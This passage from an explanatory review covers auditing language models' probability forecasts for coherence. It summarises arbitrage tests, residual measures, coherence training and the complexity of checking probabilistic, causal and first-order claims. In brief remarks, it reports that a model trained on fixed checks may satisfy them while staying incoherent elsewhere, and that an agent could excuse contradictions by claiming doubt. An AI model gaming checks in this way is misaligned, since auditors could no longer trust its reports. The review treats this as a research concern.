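Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced larger contradictions. In one experiment, the model assigned probabilities to the 14 events for each of two stocks, then to each of the 16 combinations of ranges, such as "stock A below −1 and stock B between 0 and 1". Including the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.0024.

Since a longer list can raise the profit by itself, Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists that all had eight events. Each list contained the four ranges for stock A and four combinations with stock B. In half of the lists, the four combinations made up one of stock A's ranges, so their probabilities had to sum to that range's probability. In the other half, the combinations came from different ranges and no such equation applied. The profit was about 0.001 higher on the lists with the extra equation, and about 0.002 higher in a similar experiment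 with two days.

#### Changes to the questions

Further experiments asked GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events in different ways:

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add the share of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Add instructions to start from those shares and then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
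| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, sometimes about tenfold |

The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The largest increases came when one user said they felt optimistic about the stock and another said their gut feeling was "around 70%". A user's optimism might be weak evidence about a stock, but it doesn't justify contradictory probabilities.

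A model that repeated the past shares would be perfectly coherent, because those shares come from a single set of 60 returns. This may be why listing them helped. Telling the model to adjust them may have hurt because the model made each adjustment in a separate session.

Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so most of the incoherence wasn't random. When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions together, the remaining incoherence was about what rounding would produce. The model can evidently produce coherent probabilities for these events, but it doesn't when asked one question at a time, so an auditor who asked the questions together would have found almost nothing wrong.

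Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The mean profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, several times higher than for the next day. Those forecasts can be identified as incoherent before the outcomes are known. They caution that they studied only stock returns, tested the wording changes on only one model, and do not know whether the ranking of the fifteen models would hold under such changes.

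### Probabilities that depend on a hidden cause

In a single-author preprint, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, audited seven models on a rule that requires more reasoning, the law of total probability. Suppose several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each newspaper is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The model sees the newspapers' track records and current reports, but has to infer which kind each one is. In separate sessions, it gives a probability for the plant closing, for one newspaper being careful or careless, and for the plant closing in each of those two cases. The correct answers in Potash's example fit together like this:

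0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful and a 0.742 chance of being careless. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted average of these two chances of closing must equal the direct answer, 0.307.

Potash measures the gap between a model's direct answer and the weighted average of its other answers. This gap, called the residual, is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the average, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If a model answered 0.40 directly and its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be about 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. In log-odds, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, which is useful when small risks matter.

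The other problems involved diagnosing a fault from an inspection log, estimating the effect of a treatment from a table of counts, and judging claims made up of several linked statements. Some versions gave every number needed, and others used phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

#### Separating noise from contradiction

A model may have a residual because its answers vary between sessions or because its judgements conflict. To separate the two causes, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The model is consistently incoherent if its residuals stay on the same side of zero, and only unstable if they scatter around zero.

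The calculation treats each residual as a fixed part plus random noise. The spread among the three residuals for a question gives an estimate of the noise variance, σ². Averaging the three leaves a noise variance of σ²/3, which has to be subtracted:

(persistent incoherence)² = mean over questions of (average residual)² − σ²/3

Without the subtraction, a perfectly coherent model with a noise level of 0.5 would appear to have a persistent incoherence of about 0.5/√3, or 0.29.

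| Model | Mean size of residual | Mean gap, percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
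| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, but averaging several answers would help GLM much more because most of its incoherence is noise. Gemini's contradictions mostly remain when the questions are reworded. DeepSeek V4-Pro is almost exactly right on most questions and consistently wrong on a few. The persistent figure can exceed the mean residual because it gives extra weight to large residuals and comes from a smaller set of questions.

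The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 has an estimate of zero, but its interval reaches 0.14, so it could be less coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the models answered each wording only once, "rewording noise" includes variation that would have appeared if Potash had repeated the same wording. The three wordings are also very similar, so a contradiction that persists across them might disappear with more thorough rewording.

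#### Where the contradictions appear

The models did well on simple calculations. No model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 when the newspaper and fault-diagnosis problems gave every number. Vague language alone wasn't the main difficulty either, since Claude Haiku 5.5's mean residual with verbal descriptions was 0.11 on fault diagnosis but 0.80 on linked claims.

One of DeepSeek's errors came when Potash asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, exactly the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. That figure was too high because technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the better line. DeepSeek's answers about each line separately were correct and implied 0.605.

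Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two models with the smallest mean residuals used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared each model's answers to the three wordings of each question. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

#### What a large residual implies about error

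A large residual proves that at least one of two estimates is far from the correct answer. If *a* is the log-odds of the direct answer, *d* those of the weighted average, and *t* those of the correct probability, then

|*a* − *d*| ≤ |*a* − *t*| + |*d* − *t*|

The residual is a lower bound on the combined error of the two estimates, because the distance between two points on a number line can't be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. At least one estimate must therefore be off by half the residual or more. In the textile example, the answers 0.40 and 0.307 differ by 0.41 in log-odds, so at least one of them is off by at least 0.2, whatever the correct answer is.

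The problems had known correct probabilities, so Potash could compare this bound with the actual errors. In every model, larger residuals tended to accompany larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The inequality guarantees part of this relationship.

The residual gives no upper bound on the error, because it is zero whenever both estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Even when the residual was at most 0.1, the models' direct answers had mean errors between 0.21 and 0.41. Some of that error came from problems that used verbal descriptions, where a model can reasonably take "usually" to mean a different number than Potash intended.

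The residual also doesn't identify which estimate to trust. When the residual was above 0.5, the weighted average was closer to the correct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

### What a pass means

Since a coherent forecaster can be wildly wrong, passing an audit doesn't show knowledge. Consider three simple strategies for the 14 stock events. The Brier scores assume that returns follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as before:

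| Strategy | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Give the bell curve's probabilities | 0 | 0.205 |
| Say 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Be certain that the return will be between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.38 |

The dogmatic forecaster in the last row is more coherent but far less accurate than all fifteen models. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negations and paraphrases, but it fails here because the probabilities of the four ranges would add up to 2. A richer set of events can detect that strategy, but no set can detect the dogmatic forecaster.

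Dragonevskiy found something close to dogmatism in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters that was nearly certain of almost everything. The median arbitrage profit against it was only 0.0001 when all the questions had the same format, but Dragonevskiy argues that its near-certainty explains at least part of this apparent coherence. When the same question was asked in two formats, a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of more than 0.25 on 13% of the statements by betting on the model's answers. The model was coherent about national capitals, but its answers often conflicted when it compared the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers.

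Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent without retraining the model. They built a correction layer that asks the model several related questions, finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's original answers, and returns those instead. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules that the layer used, but their accuracy and their coherence on other rules did not reliably improve. These tests were preliminary and covered only a few versions of the layer.

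This is consistent with the theorem that moving a list to the nearest coherent one always improves its Brier score, because the theorem applies to the whole list, and an individual answer can get worse. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation. The nearest coherent answers are 0.8 and 0.2. If the statement is true, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the error on the statement itself rises from 0.01 to 0.04, which is worse for a user who asked only about the statement.

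In practice, a layer that averages each question's probability with that of its next paraphrase can also leave the answers inconsistent. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the layer will return roughly 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase.

One plausible explanation for why coherence and accuracy go together across models is that learning to forecast makes a model more coherent, while forcing it to be coherent teaches it little about the world. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues that supports the first half. They trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts, and it became more coherent although they had not trained it for coherence. If this explanation is right, an incoherence score is useful for comparing models that have not been trained to pass the audit, but less informative for models that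 have.

### Training models to be coherent

Ordinary training does not necessarily produce coherence. Dragonevskiy argues this with an example in which half of a language model's training text comes from an author who believes a claim, and half from one who rejects it. The believer wrote 80% of the formal passages and the sceptic wrote 80% of the casual ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal contexts and 0.2 in casual ones. More data won't remove the difference, because style is evidence of who is writing. But when a user chooses between formal and casual wording, that choice is not evidence about the claim. The argument applies to models trained only to predict text, whereas developers train assistants further before releasing them.

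Andrews proposes adding the arbitrage profit, which can be computed without human labels, to the training objective as a penalty. A second model could search for questions on which the first gives inconsistent answers. Andrews intends the penalty to supplement other objectives.

In a first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions, with a penalty for incoherence across negations and question formats. Two of the four runs collapsed. Probing revealed two kinds of failure. The model either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

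The second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known, and eight of ten runs avoided collapse. The median profit from betting on a statement and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained on the facts alone. Accuracy on new facts was similar, at 85% and 83% respectively.

Later tests showed that the Brier penalty accounted for part of the improvement. Without any incoherence penalty, it reduced the negation profit to 0.12 but did not make answers agree more across question formats. The incoherence penalty produced that gain. Results were less stable in a 7-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell to 51% in one of four runs. These experiments come from a single-author preprint and used models much smaller than those in commercial assistants.

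A model could also learn to satisfy the rules it is trained on and remain incoherent elsewhere. Fluri and colleagues saw a small sign of this when they changed only GPT-4's instructions. Telling it to consider the opposite question reduced large violations of the negation rule from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for its answers to a whole group of related questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend an adversary that keeps searching for new contradictions, because a model may learn to exploit any fixed set of checks.

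### Deciding how statements are related

Every audit relies on logical relations, which are easy to judge for ranges of stock returns but much harder for questions in ordinary language.

Paleka and colleagues give an example of a forecasting question titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" Its criteria allow a landing up to 31 December 2030, so if people landed in mid-2030, the answer would be "no" by the title and "yes" by the criteria. If an auditor wrote the opposite question from the title alone, a model could coherently give the two questions probabilities that sum to more than 1.

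Researchers increasingly use language models to write the questions and judge how they relate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o combine questions with "and", "or" and "not", and used another model query to reject combinations that didn't have the intended meaning. Fluri and colleagues checked their automatically generated paraphrases by hand, but say they may have missed some that a reader could interpret as describing different events.

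The judge's mistakes matter more as forecasters become more coherent. For example, a judge might wrongly label 50 of an audit's 1,000 question pairs as equivalent. If the forecaster correctly gives different answers to all 50 and contradicts itself on 20 other pairs, the audit will report 70 contradictions, 50 of which are the judge's mistakes. If the judge and the forecaster are similar models, they may also misread a question in the same way, which would hide a real contradiction.

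Dragonevskiy tested whether models respected the rule that if A and "if A then B" are both true, B must be true. The apparent violations were very large, with median profits between 0.35 and 0.50. But in formal logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and people rarely use "if" that way. A model that understood "if" in the ordinary sense could fail the test without contradicting itself, so Dragonevskiy left these results out of the main score.

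An auditor can allow for doubt about whether two questions mean the same thing by adding that doubt to the list of claims. If there is at most a 5% chance that the questions have different answers, their probabilities can coherently differ by up to 0.05, and only a larger gap proves a contradiction. But if the agent chooses that percentage, it can excuse almost any inconsistency by claiming enough doubt.

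Another solution is to choose rules that depend on as few judgements as possible. In Potash's audit, Gemini split the linked claims into separate statements, and Claude helped check the results. A mistake in this process could introduce errors into the probabilities treated as correct. But the coherence test would still be valid as long as the hidden possibilities covered every case without overlapping, because the law of total probability holds however those possibilities relate to the final claim.

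## How richer claims make checking harder

The audits of language models tested numbers that the models had stated. But an agent can make claims about probabilities without stating the probabilities themselves. It might claim that rain is twice as likely as snow, that two failures are independent, or that no patient has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. A checker can still test whether some joint distribution makes all the claims true. The same test can determine whether the claims imply a given conclusion, because they do exactly when adding its negation makes them inconsistent. How long the test takes depends on what kinds of claims the agent's language allows.

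### Comparisons and weighted sums

The simplest language can only compare probabilities, as in "rain is at least as likely as snow", and cannot express how much more likely one event is than another. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives the example of an event whose probability is 2/3 under one distribution and 3/5 under another. The event is more likely than its opposite in both cases, so comparing it with its opposite cannot tell the distributions apart. A language with addition can, because the event is exactly twice as likely as its opposite only under the first distribution.

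Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1990), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, studied a language of linear inequalities. In this language, an agent can claim that rain has a probability below 1/3, or that rain is at least twice as likely as snow. The agent can also join such claims with "and", "or" and "not", as in "either rain has a probability below 1/3, or a late train is more likely than not". A list of stated probabilities is a special case, since "0.6 for rain" is a linear equation.

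Fagin and colleagues proved that checking this language is NP-complete, so the extra freedom doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class than plain comparisons or ordinary logic without probabilities. This is because satisfiable claims always have a small model, a distribution that uses only a few atoms.

Suppose some distribution over a hundred basic statements satisfies the claims. It may give positive probability to all 10³⁰ atoms. It also gives a probability to each of the *n* events that the claims mention, and we can treat those *n* values as if the agent had stated them. By the fact about linear equations that put PSAT in NP, some distribution that gives positive probability to at most *n* + 1 atoms produces the same values. The claims depend only on those values, so the smaller distribution satisfies them too.

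A certificate can therefore name the atoms and specify which of the inequalities hold. This leaves a small linear program. If the program has a solution, it has one in fractions short enough to write down.

### Conditional probabilities and independence

The claim "the probability of a late train given rain is at least 0.7" is linear, just as an exact conditional probability is, because multiplying out leaves only one unknown in each term:

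P(late and rain) ≥ 0.7 × P(rain)

If rain is impossible, both sides are zero and the inequality holds trivially. To exclude that case, a checker has to add the condition that P(rain) is positive.

Now suppose the agent claims that a late train is at least as likely given rain as given snow. Multiplying out gives

P(late and rain) × P(snow) ≥ P(late and snow) × P(rain)

Here unknown probabilities are multiplied together, so the inequality is no longer linear. This happens only because the two conditions differ. If the agent compares the probability of a late train given rain with that of a cancelled train given rain, the probability of rain drops out and the inequality stays linear.

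Independence claims also involve products, since rain and a late train are independent when P(rain and late) = P(rain) × P(late). If the agent has stated either probability, the equation is linear. For example, if the agent gives 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for a late train, the only coherent probability for both is 0.3. The equation is nonlinear, and harder to check, when the agent claims independence without stating either probability. Auditors who tested models against Bayes' rule avoided this problem because the models had stated all four probabilities, so the auditors only had to multiply them.

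Linear programming fails on claims of independence because it requires any mixture of solutions to also be a solution. If two distributions both satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does any weighted average of them, but events that are independent in both distributions may not be independent in the average. For example, rain and a late train are independent if both are certain, and also if both are impossible. In an equal mixture of those two distributions, each event has a probability of 0.5, and so does their conjunction, but independence would require the conjunction to have a probability of 0.25.

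Products can also force probabilities to be irrational. Mossé and colleagues give the example of two events, A and B, that are as likely to occur together as not, where the probability of A given B equals the probability of B. Then P(A and B) equals both 1/2 and P(B) squared, so P(B) is 1/√2. A certificate that lists atoms with exact fractions cannot describe this distribution.

### The existential theory of the reals

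The small-model argument still works when claims contain products, because it preserves the probability of every event the claims mention. If any distribution satisfies the claims, a checker can find one with few atoms. The hard part is now the probabilities of those atoms.

Finding them means solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements that such a system has a solution in real numbers. One example is the statement that some *x* greater than 1 satisfies *x*² − *x* − 1 = 0, as the golden ratio does. Computer scientists write ∃ℝ for the class of problems they can quickly translate into questions of this kind. It includes every problem in NP, and John Canny proved in 1988 that it lies within PSPACE. A checker can therefore always decide the question with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable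 time. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ differs from either NP or PSPACE.

Mossé and colleagues showed that checking whether probability claims are consistent is ∃ℝ-complete when the claims can contain arbitrary sums and products of probabilities. They also showed that the problem is just as hard for a much weaker language that can only compare conditional probabilities.

To prove this, they start from a problem that other researchers had already shown to be ∃ℝ-complete. It has *n* unknown numbers between 1/2 and 2, linked by equations of the forms *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* = *xₖ* and *xᵢxⱼ* = 1, and the question is whether the equations have a solution. The proof translates them into claims about events:

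1. Represent each number *xᵢ* by an event with probability *xᵢ*/2*n*. These probabilities lie between 1/4*n* and 1/*n*.
2. For each product, claim that events *i* and *j* are independent and occur together with probability 1/4*n*². This makes *xᵢxⱼ* equal to 1.
3. For each sum, introduce two mutually exclusive events with the same probabilities as events *i* and *j*, and claim that one or other of them occurs exactly as often as event *k*.

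The claims can all be true together exactly when the equations have a solution. So a list of simple claims about independence and equal chances can encode any problem in polynomial algebra.

The jump to ∃ℝ matters in practice because SAT solvers and other standard methods for NP-complete problems do not carry over if ∃ℝ is larger than NP, as most researchers believe (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023, *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality*). Column generation, for example, uses a SAT solver to find new atoms for a linear program, so it depends on the claims being linear.

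Some natural claims need more than polynomials. An agent might claim that one forecast is more informative than another, and entropy, the usual measure of information, contains logarithms. Mossé and colleagues note that adding logarithms or exponentials leads to Alfred Tarski's open question of whether any algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that involve exponentiation. Nobody knows whether a checker could exist for a language that combines these functions with products.

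### Causal claims

Many of the claims people want from an AI adviser are about what would happen if somebody acted. These claims describe an intervention, such as "giving people the drug would make them recover more often". Such a claim can be false even when the corresponding association, "people who took the drug recovered more often", is true. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) gives the example of a useless vaccine against a disease that exists only in a laboratory. A random process either exposes a person to the disease or vaccinates them and keeps them away from it. No vaccinated person ever falls ill, but vaccinating somebody who is about to be exposed would not protect them.

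No list of purely probabilistic claims can settle what would happen if someone intervened on a system. Mossé and colleagues give an example of two systems, each with two switches that are on half the time, independently of each other. Because the joint distribution is the same in both systems, an observer who never touches the switches cannot tell which system it is. But if the first switch is forced on, the second has a probability of 1/2 of being on in one system and 3/4 in the other.

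Causal claims therefore express much more, but for the languages considered so far they don't move the problem into a harder class. It remains NP-complete with linear inequalities and ∃ℝ-complete with products. Mossé and colleagues prove this by replacing atoms with longer descriptions, which list the value every variable would take under each intervention the claims mention. A checker can quickly confirm that a description fits a proposed order of causes, in which later variables never affect earlier ones. The small-model argument then shows that a few descriptions are enough, and the checker treats them as ordinary atoms.

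### Sums over many variables

Suppose an agent claims that a drug's effect equals the effect in each group of patients, averaged over the groups:

P(recovery if given the drug) = Σ*z* P(recovery given the drug and *z*) × P(*z*)

Here *z* ranges over every combination of the patients' background conditions. The sum has two terms if there is one yes-or-no condition, and more than a billion if there are thirty. The agent can write the claim in one line by using a summation sign.

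Van der Zander and colleagues worked out how much harder this abbreviation makes checking. They showed that checking claims in a language with products and summation signs is complete for a class they call succ∃ℝ, where *succ* is short for succinct. A problem in this class amounts to a polynomial system that may be exponentially large but is described by a small circuit. *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (2024) defines the circuit as one that takes any position in the formula and computes which symbol is there. A small circuit can similarly describe a predictor by computing any one of its many probabilities on request.

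The new class contains NEXPTIME, whose problems have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It lies within EXPSPACE, whose problems may need exponential memory. Computer scientists have proved that the hardest problems in NEXPTIME, and therefore in the new class, have no polynomial-time solution, but no one has proved this for NP-complete or ∃ℝ-complete problems.

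The small-model argument no longer helps, because a short claim can now mention a vast number of events. Take a hundred yes-or-no variables and the claim

Σ*x* Σ*y* (P(*x*) − P(*y*))² = 0

where *x* and *y* each range over all the atoms. A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so the claim means that all the atoms are equally likely. Any distribution that satisfies it gives a positive probability to every one of the 10³⁰ atoms, and a certificate that lists them would never end in practice.

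Part of the jump arises because computer scientists measure a checker's work relative to the length of the input. The agent could write out the drug claim in the language without summation signs, but the claim would be a billion terms long. A checker faces the same work either way, but the summation sign lets an agent create that work by writing very little.

Claims with sums are easier to check when they contain no products, but checking them can still be very hard. Ganian and colleagues report that the linear language with summation signs is NEXPTIME-complete when it includes counterfactual claims, such as a claim about the chance that a hospitalised patient would have avoided hospital by taking a medication.

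### Claims about every individual

So far every claim has concerned a fixed list of events. First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", which range over individuals. Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* describes two ways to use probability in such a language. It can describe a population, as in "more than 90% of birds fly", or a degree of belief, as in "the probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9", where Tweety is a particular bird. A safety claim such as "for every patient, the probability of harm is at most one in a thousand" is about degrees of belief.

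A sentence is valid if it is true in every model. A finite set of claims is contradictory exactly when the sentence saying they are not all true is valid. In ordinary first-order logic, no algorithm can decide validity in every case, but a program can list all the valid sentences one by one. If the claims are contradictory, the program will eventually list that sentence, but there is no general way to know in advance how long that will take.

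Adding probability to the language removes even that guarantee. Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern proved in 1994 that no program can list all the valid sentences without also listing some that aren't valid. In *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026) show that deciding validity is Π²₁-complete, which is far harder than Turing's halting problem. For degrees of belief, this holds even if the language has only a single property, such as "is harmed". For populations, a single relation between two individuals, such as "knows", is enough. Any sound proof system must therefore miss some contradictions, and no program can confirm every consistent set of claims without also confirming some inconsistent ones.

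Abadi and Halpern's proof relied on products, but Speranski and Grefenshtein show that the problem is just as hard in a language without addition or multiplication. That language has only equations between two probabilities and comparisons of a probability with an unknown number.

The proof uses individuals to build arithmetic. If the individuals are machine components and the property is "fails", each component has its own event, "this component fails". An agent can claim that two components never fail together, that they are equally likely to fail, and that the chance of either failing equals the chance of a third failing. Each of the two is then half as likely to fail as the third, although the agent has used only equations. If every component of a certain kind has another of that kind that is half as likely to fail, the halving never stops, and the resulting sequence can stand for the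 natural numbers.

Speranski and Grefenshtein then arrange mutually exclusive events in an infinite grid with numbered rows and columns. Another event, made up of selected cells, can represent any set of pairs of numbers. A valid sentence must hold in every model, and so for every such set. This lets a sentence about failing components encode questions about sets of numbers that no program can answer in general. Removing claims about unknown real numbers makes the problem less difficult, but there is still no way to list the valid sentences. Speranski (2017) observes that this is common in probability logics with quantifiers.

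Some contradictions remain easy to spot, such as the one between "every patient has at most a 0.1% risk" and "this patient has a 5% risk". But the theorems rule out a single procedure that an auditor could trust to check any claim an agent might make.

### Limiting how claims connect

Limiting how many variables depend on each other can make checking feasible again. Pairwise checks are enough when the pairs form no loop, and Ganian and colleagues extend this to larger groups. They draw a dot for each variable and a line between two variables whenever a single probability in the list mentions both. Treewidth measures how far this drawing is from a tree. To find it, one arranges the variables in overlapping groups, called bags, and links the bags to form a tree. Any two variables joined by a line must share a bag, and the bags that contain any one variable must be connected. The treewidth is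 one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that makes the largest bag as small as possible.

For linear claims, their method works as follows:

1. For each bag, create an unknown for every combination of its variables' values. Require these unknowns to be non-negative and sum to 1.
2. Require neighbouring bags to give the same probabilities to the variables they share.
3. Replace each probability in the claims by a sum of unknowns from a bag that contains all its variables.
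4. Solve the resulting linear program.

If the program has a solution, the checker can build a joint distribution by adding one variable at a time, as it can for pairs that form no loop.

Here is their own example, with four events and three claims:

- P(A and C) is at least 1/2.
- P(B or C) is at least twice P(C or D).
- P(D) is at least 1/3.

The bags are {A, C}, {B, C} and {C, D}, with some single-variable bags between them. The first claim makes P(C) at least 1/2, so P(C or D) is also at least 1/2. The second claim then forces P(B or C) to be 1 and P(C or D) to be exactly 1/2. In one solution to the program, B always happens, and A, C and D all happen with probability 1/2 and otherwise none of them does.

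Four events have only 16 atoms, so the method doesn't reduce the number of unknowns here. But in a chain of a hundred yes-or-no events, where each probability involves at most two neighbouring events, it needs fewer than 600 unknowns instead of about 10³⁰. It also detects contradictions that checking pairs would miss, because any three events that are all linked to each other must share a bag.

If the number of values per variable is also limited, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the exponential part of the running time depends only on the treewidth and the number of values, while the rest grows as a fixed power of the length of the list. If each variable may have many values, that power can grow with the treewidth, and Ganian and colleagues give evidence that this is unavoidable.

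This fast method fails for several kinds of claim. If claims can multiply probabilities, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even when no probability mentions more than one variable, because the products link variables that the drawing leaves unconnected. Allowing "or" between whole claims also breaks the method. An agent can then claim that each event is either certain or impossible, which turns probabilities back into true-or-false variables and lets the agent pose any ordinary logic puzzle. Causal claims break the method even if the drawing contains only separate pairs, because they can leave open which member of each pair influences the other, and each open choice can act as a true-or-false variable.

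The limit on connections matters too. "The chance that any of these hundred components fails is below 1%" involves a hundred variables, which must all go in one bag. The auditor can sometimes avoid this by adding intermediate events, such as "at least one of the first two fails" and "at least one of the first three fails". Each event depends only on the previous one and one more component. This doesn't help if the agent also gives a joint probability for every pair of components, because then the variables can't be arranged into small bags.

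Ganian and colleagues' method for linear causal and counterfactual claims tries every causal order and solves a linear program for each. The computation it needs depends on the total number of variables and values. Each program has 32,768 unknowns for four yes-or-no variables and about two billion for five.

### Limiting what a claim can contain

Another approach is to restrict the claims themselves. Potyka (2018), in *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation*, considers agents that assign probabilities to arguments. If one argument attacks another, their probabilities must sum to at most 1. If one supports another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. These rules are linear, and each probability in them is for a single argument.

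Such claims are easy to check because a distribution that treats all the events as independent can match any probabilities assigned to the individual events. The checker can therefore ignore atoms and solve a linear program with one unknown per event. Potyka shows that the problem becomes intractable as soon as agents can state probabilities for two arguments joined by "and" or "or", or can join two claims with "or".

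The auditor loses any direct way to express how events relate. Suppose only one of three suspects can be guilty, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.5. The rule for attacking arguments allows this, since no two of the probabilities sum to more than 1. The auditor could add a constraint that all three sum to at most 1, but would have to derive it by hand, because the language cannot express that only one suspect can be guilty.

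Another restriction is to allow little more than claims that certain statements cannot be true together. In *Consistency Checking and Querying in Probabilistic Databases under Integrity Constraints*, Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi (2013) study databases in which each record has a probability of being correct and some records cannot be correct together. In their example, a hotel database lists two standard rooms at 120 a night and a suite at 70, but a rule says that standard rooms never cost more than suites. The suite's record therefore conflicts with each of the others. Probabilities of 3/4 for one standard room and 1/2 for the suite are inconsistent, because the two records cannot both be correct and their probabilities sum to more than 1.

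If all three records have a probability of 1/2, the database is consistent only if either both standard rooms are correct or the suite is. The probability that both standard rooms are correct is therefore 1/2. A checker who ignored the rule and assumed that the records were independent would calculate 1/4.

This problem is also NP-complete in general. Flesca and colleagues found fast methods for conflicts that form a ring or a certain kind of tree, and for some forms of rule regardless of how the conflicts are arranged. The conflicts among the three suspects form a ring, so these methods would find the contradiction. But an auditor who can only forbid combinations cannot require that at least one record is correct, or that one record is correct whenever another is.

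Compact sums allow a similar compromise. If claims can nest at most, say, three summation signs, the checker can write out every sum in full at a manageable length. But the agent can then no longer average over thirty background conditions in a single claim.

### Fixing the individuals in advance

First-order claims become decidable if the auditor fixes a finite list of individuals. "Every patient has at most a 0.1% risk" becomes one inequality for each patient on the list, all of which must hold, and "some patient has a risk above 5%" becomes a list of inequalities joined by "or". If the claims don't quantify over unknown real numbers, the result is in one of the quantifier-free languages and can be checked with the methods for that language.

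The expanded list can still be enormous. For ten people, there are a hundred basic statements about who knows whom, including whether each person knows themselves, and about 10³⁰ atoms. The auditor also has to choose the population size beforehand. If the agent claims only that the population is finite, a checker can try populations of one, two, three and so on, and will eventually find a model if one exists. But if the claims are contradictory, the search may never end, and no algorithm can recognise every such case.

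This restriction removes the claims that make first-order logic attractive for safety, because a check over 500 named patients establishes nothing about any other patient. Abadi and Halpern found one exception for claims about populations. Validity is decidable without any limit on the population if the language has properties of single individuals but no relations between them. An auditor can then check claims such as "most patients who take the drug improve", but not "most patients know somebody who improved".

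The table compares the languages. "Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the claims.

| Language | Example | Cost of checking | What the agent or auditor cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | "Rain is at least as likely as snow" | NP-complete | How much more likely |
| Linear inequalities | "Rain is at least twice as likely as snow" | NP-complete | Independence of events with unknown probabilities |
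| Sums and products | "Rain and delays are independent" | ∃ℝ-complete, within PSPACE | Averages over many variables in a short claim |
| Either of the last two, with causal claims | "Vaccination would lower the risk" | Same class as without causal claims | Same as without causal claims |
| Products with compact sums | "This is the drug's effect, averaged over thirty conditions" | succ∃ℝ-complete, provably not polynomial | Claims about every member of an unlimited population |
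| First-order logic with probability | "Every patient's risk is at most 0.1%" | No program can list all the valid sentences | How beliefs change over time, or claims about the agent's own answers |
| Linear claims with low treewidth | Probabilities for neighbouring events in a chain | Polynomial for a fixed treewidth and number of values | Densely connected events, products, causal claims, "or" between claims |
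| Linear claims about single events | "These two probabilities sum to at most 1" | Polynomial | The probability of two events together |
| Exclusions that form a ring or suitable tree | "These two records can't both be correct" | Polynomial | "If one is correct, so is the other" |
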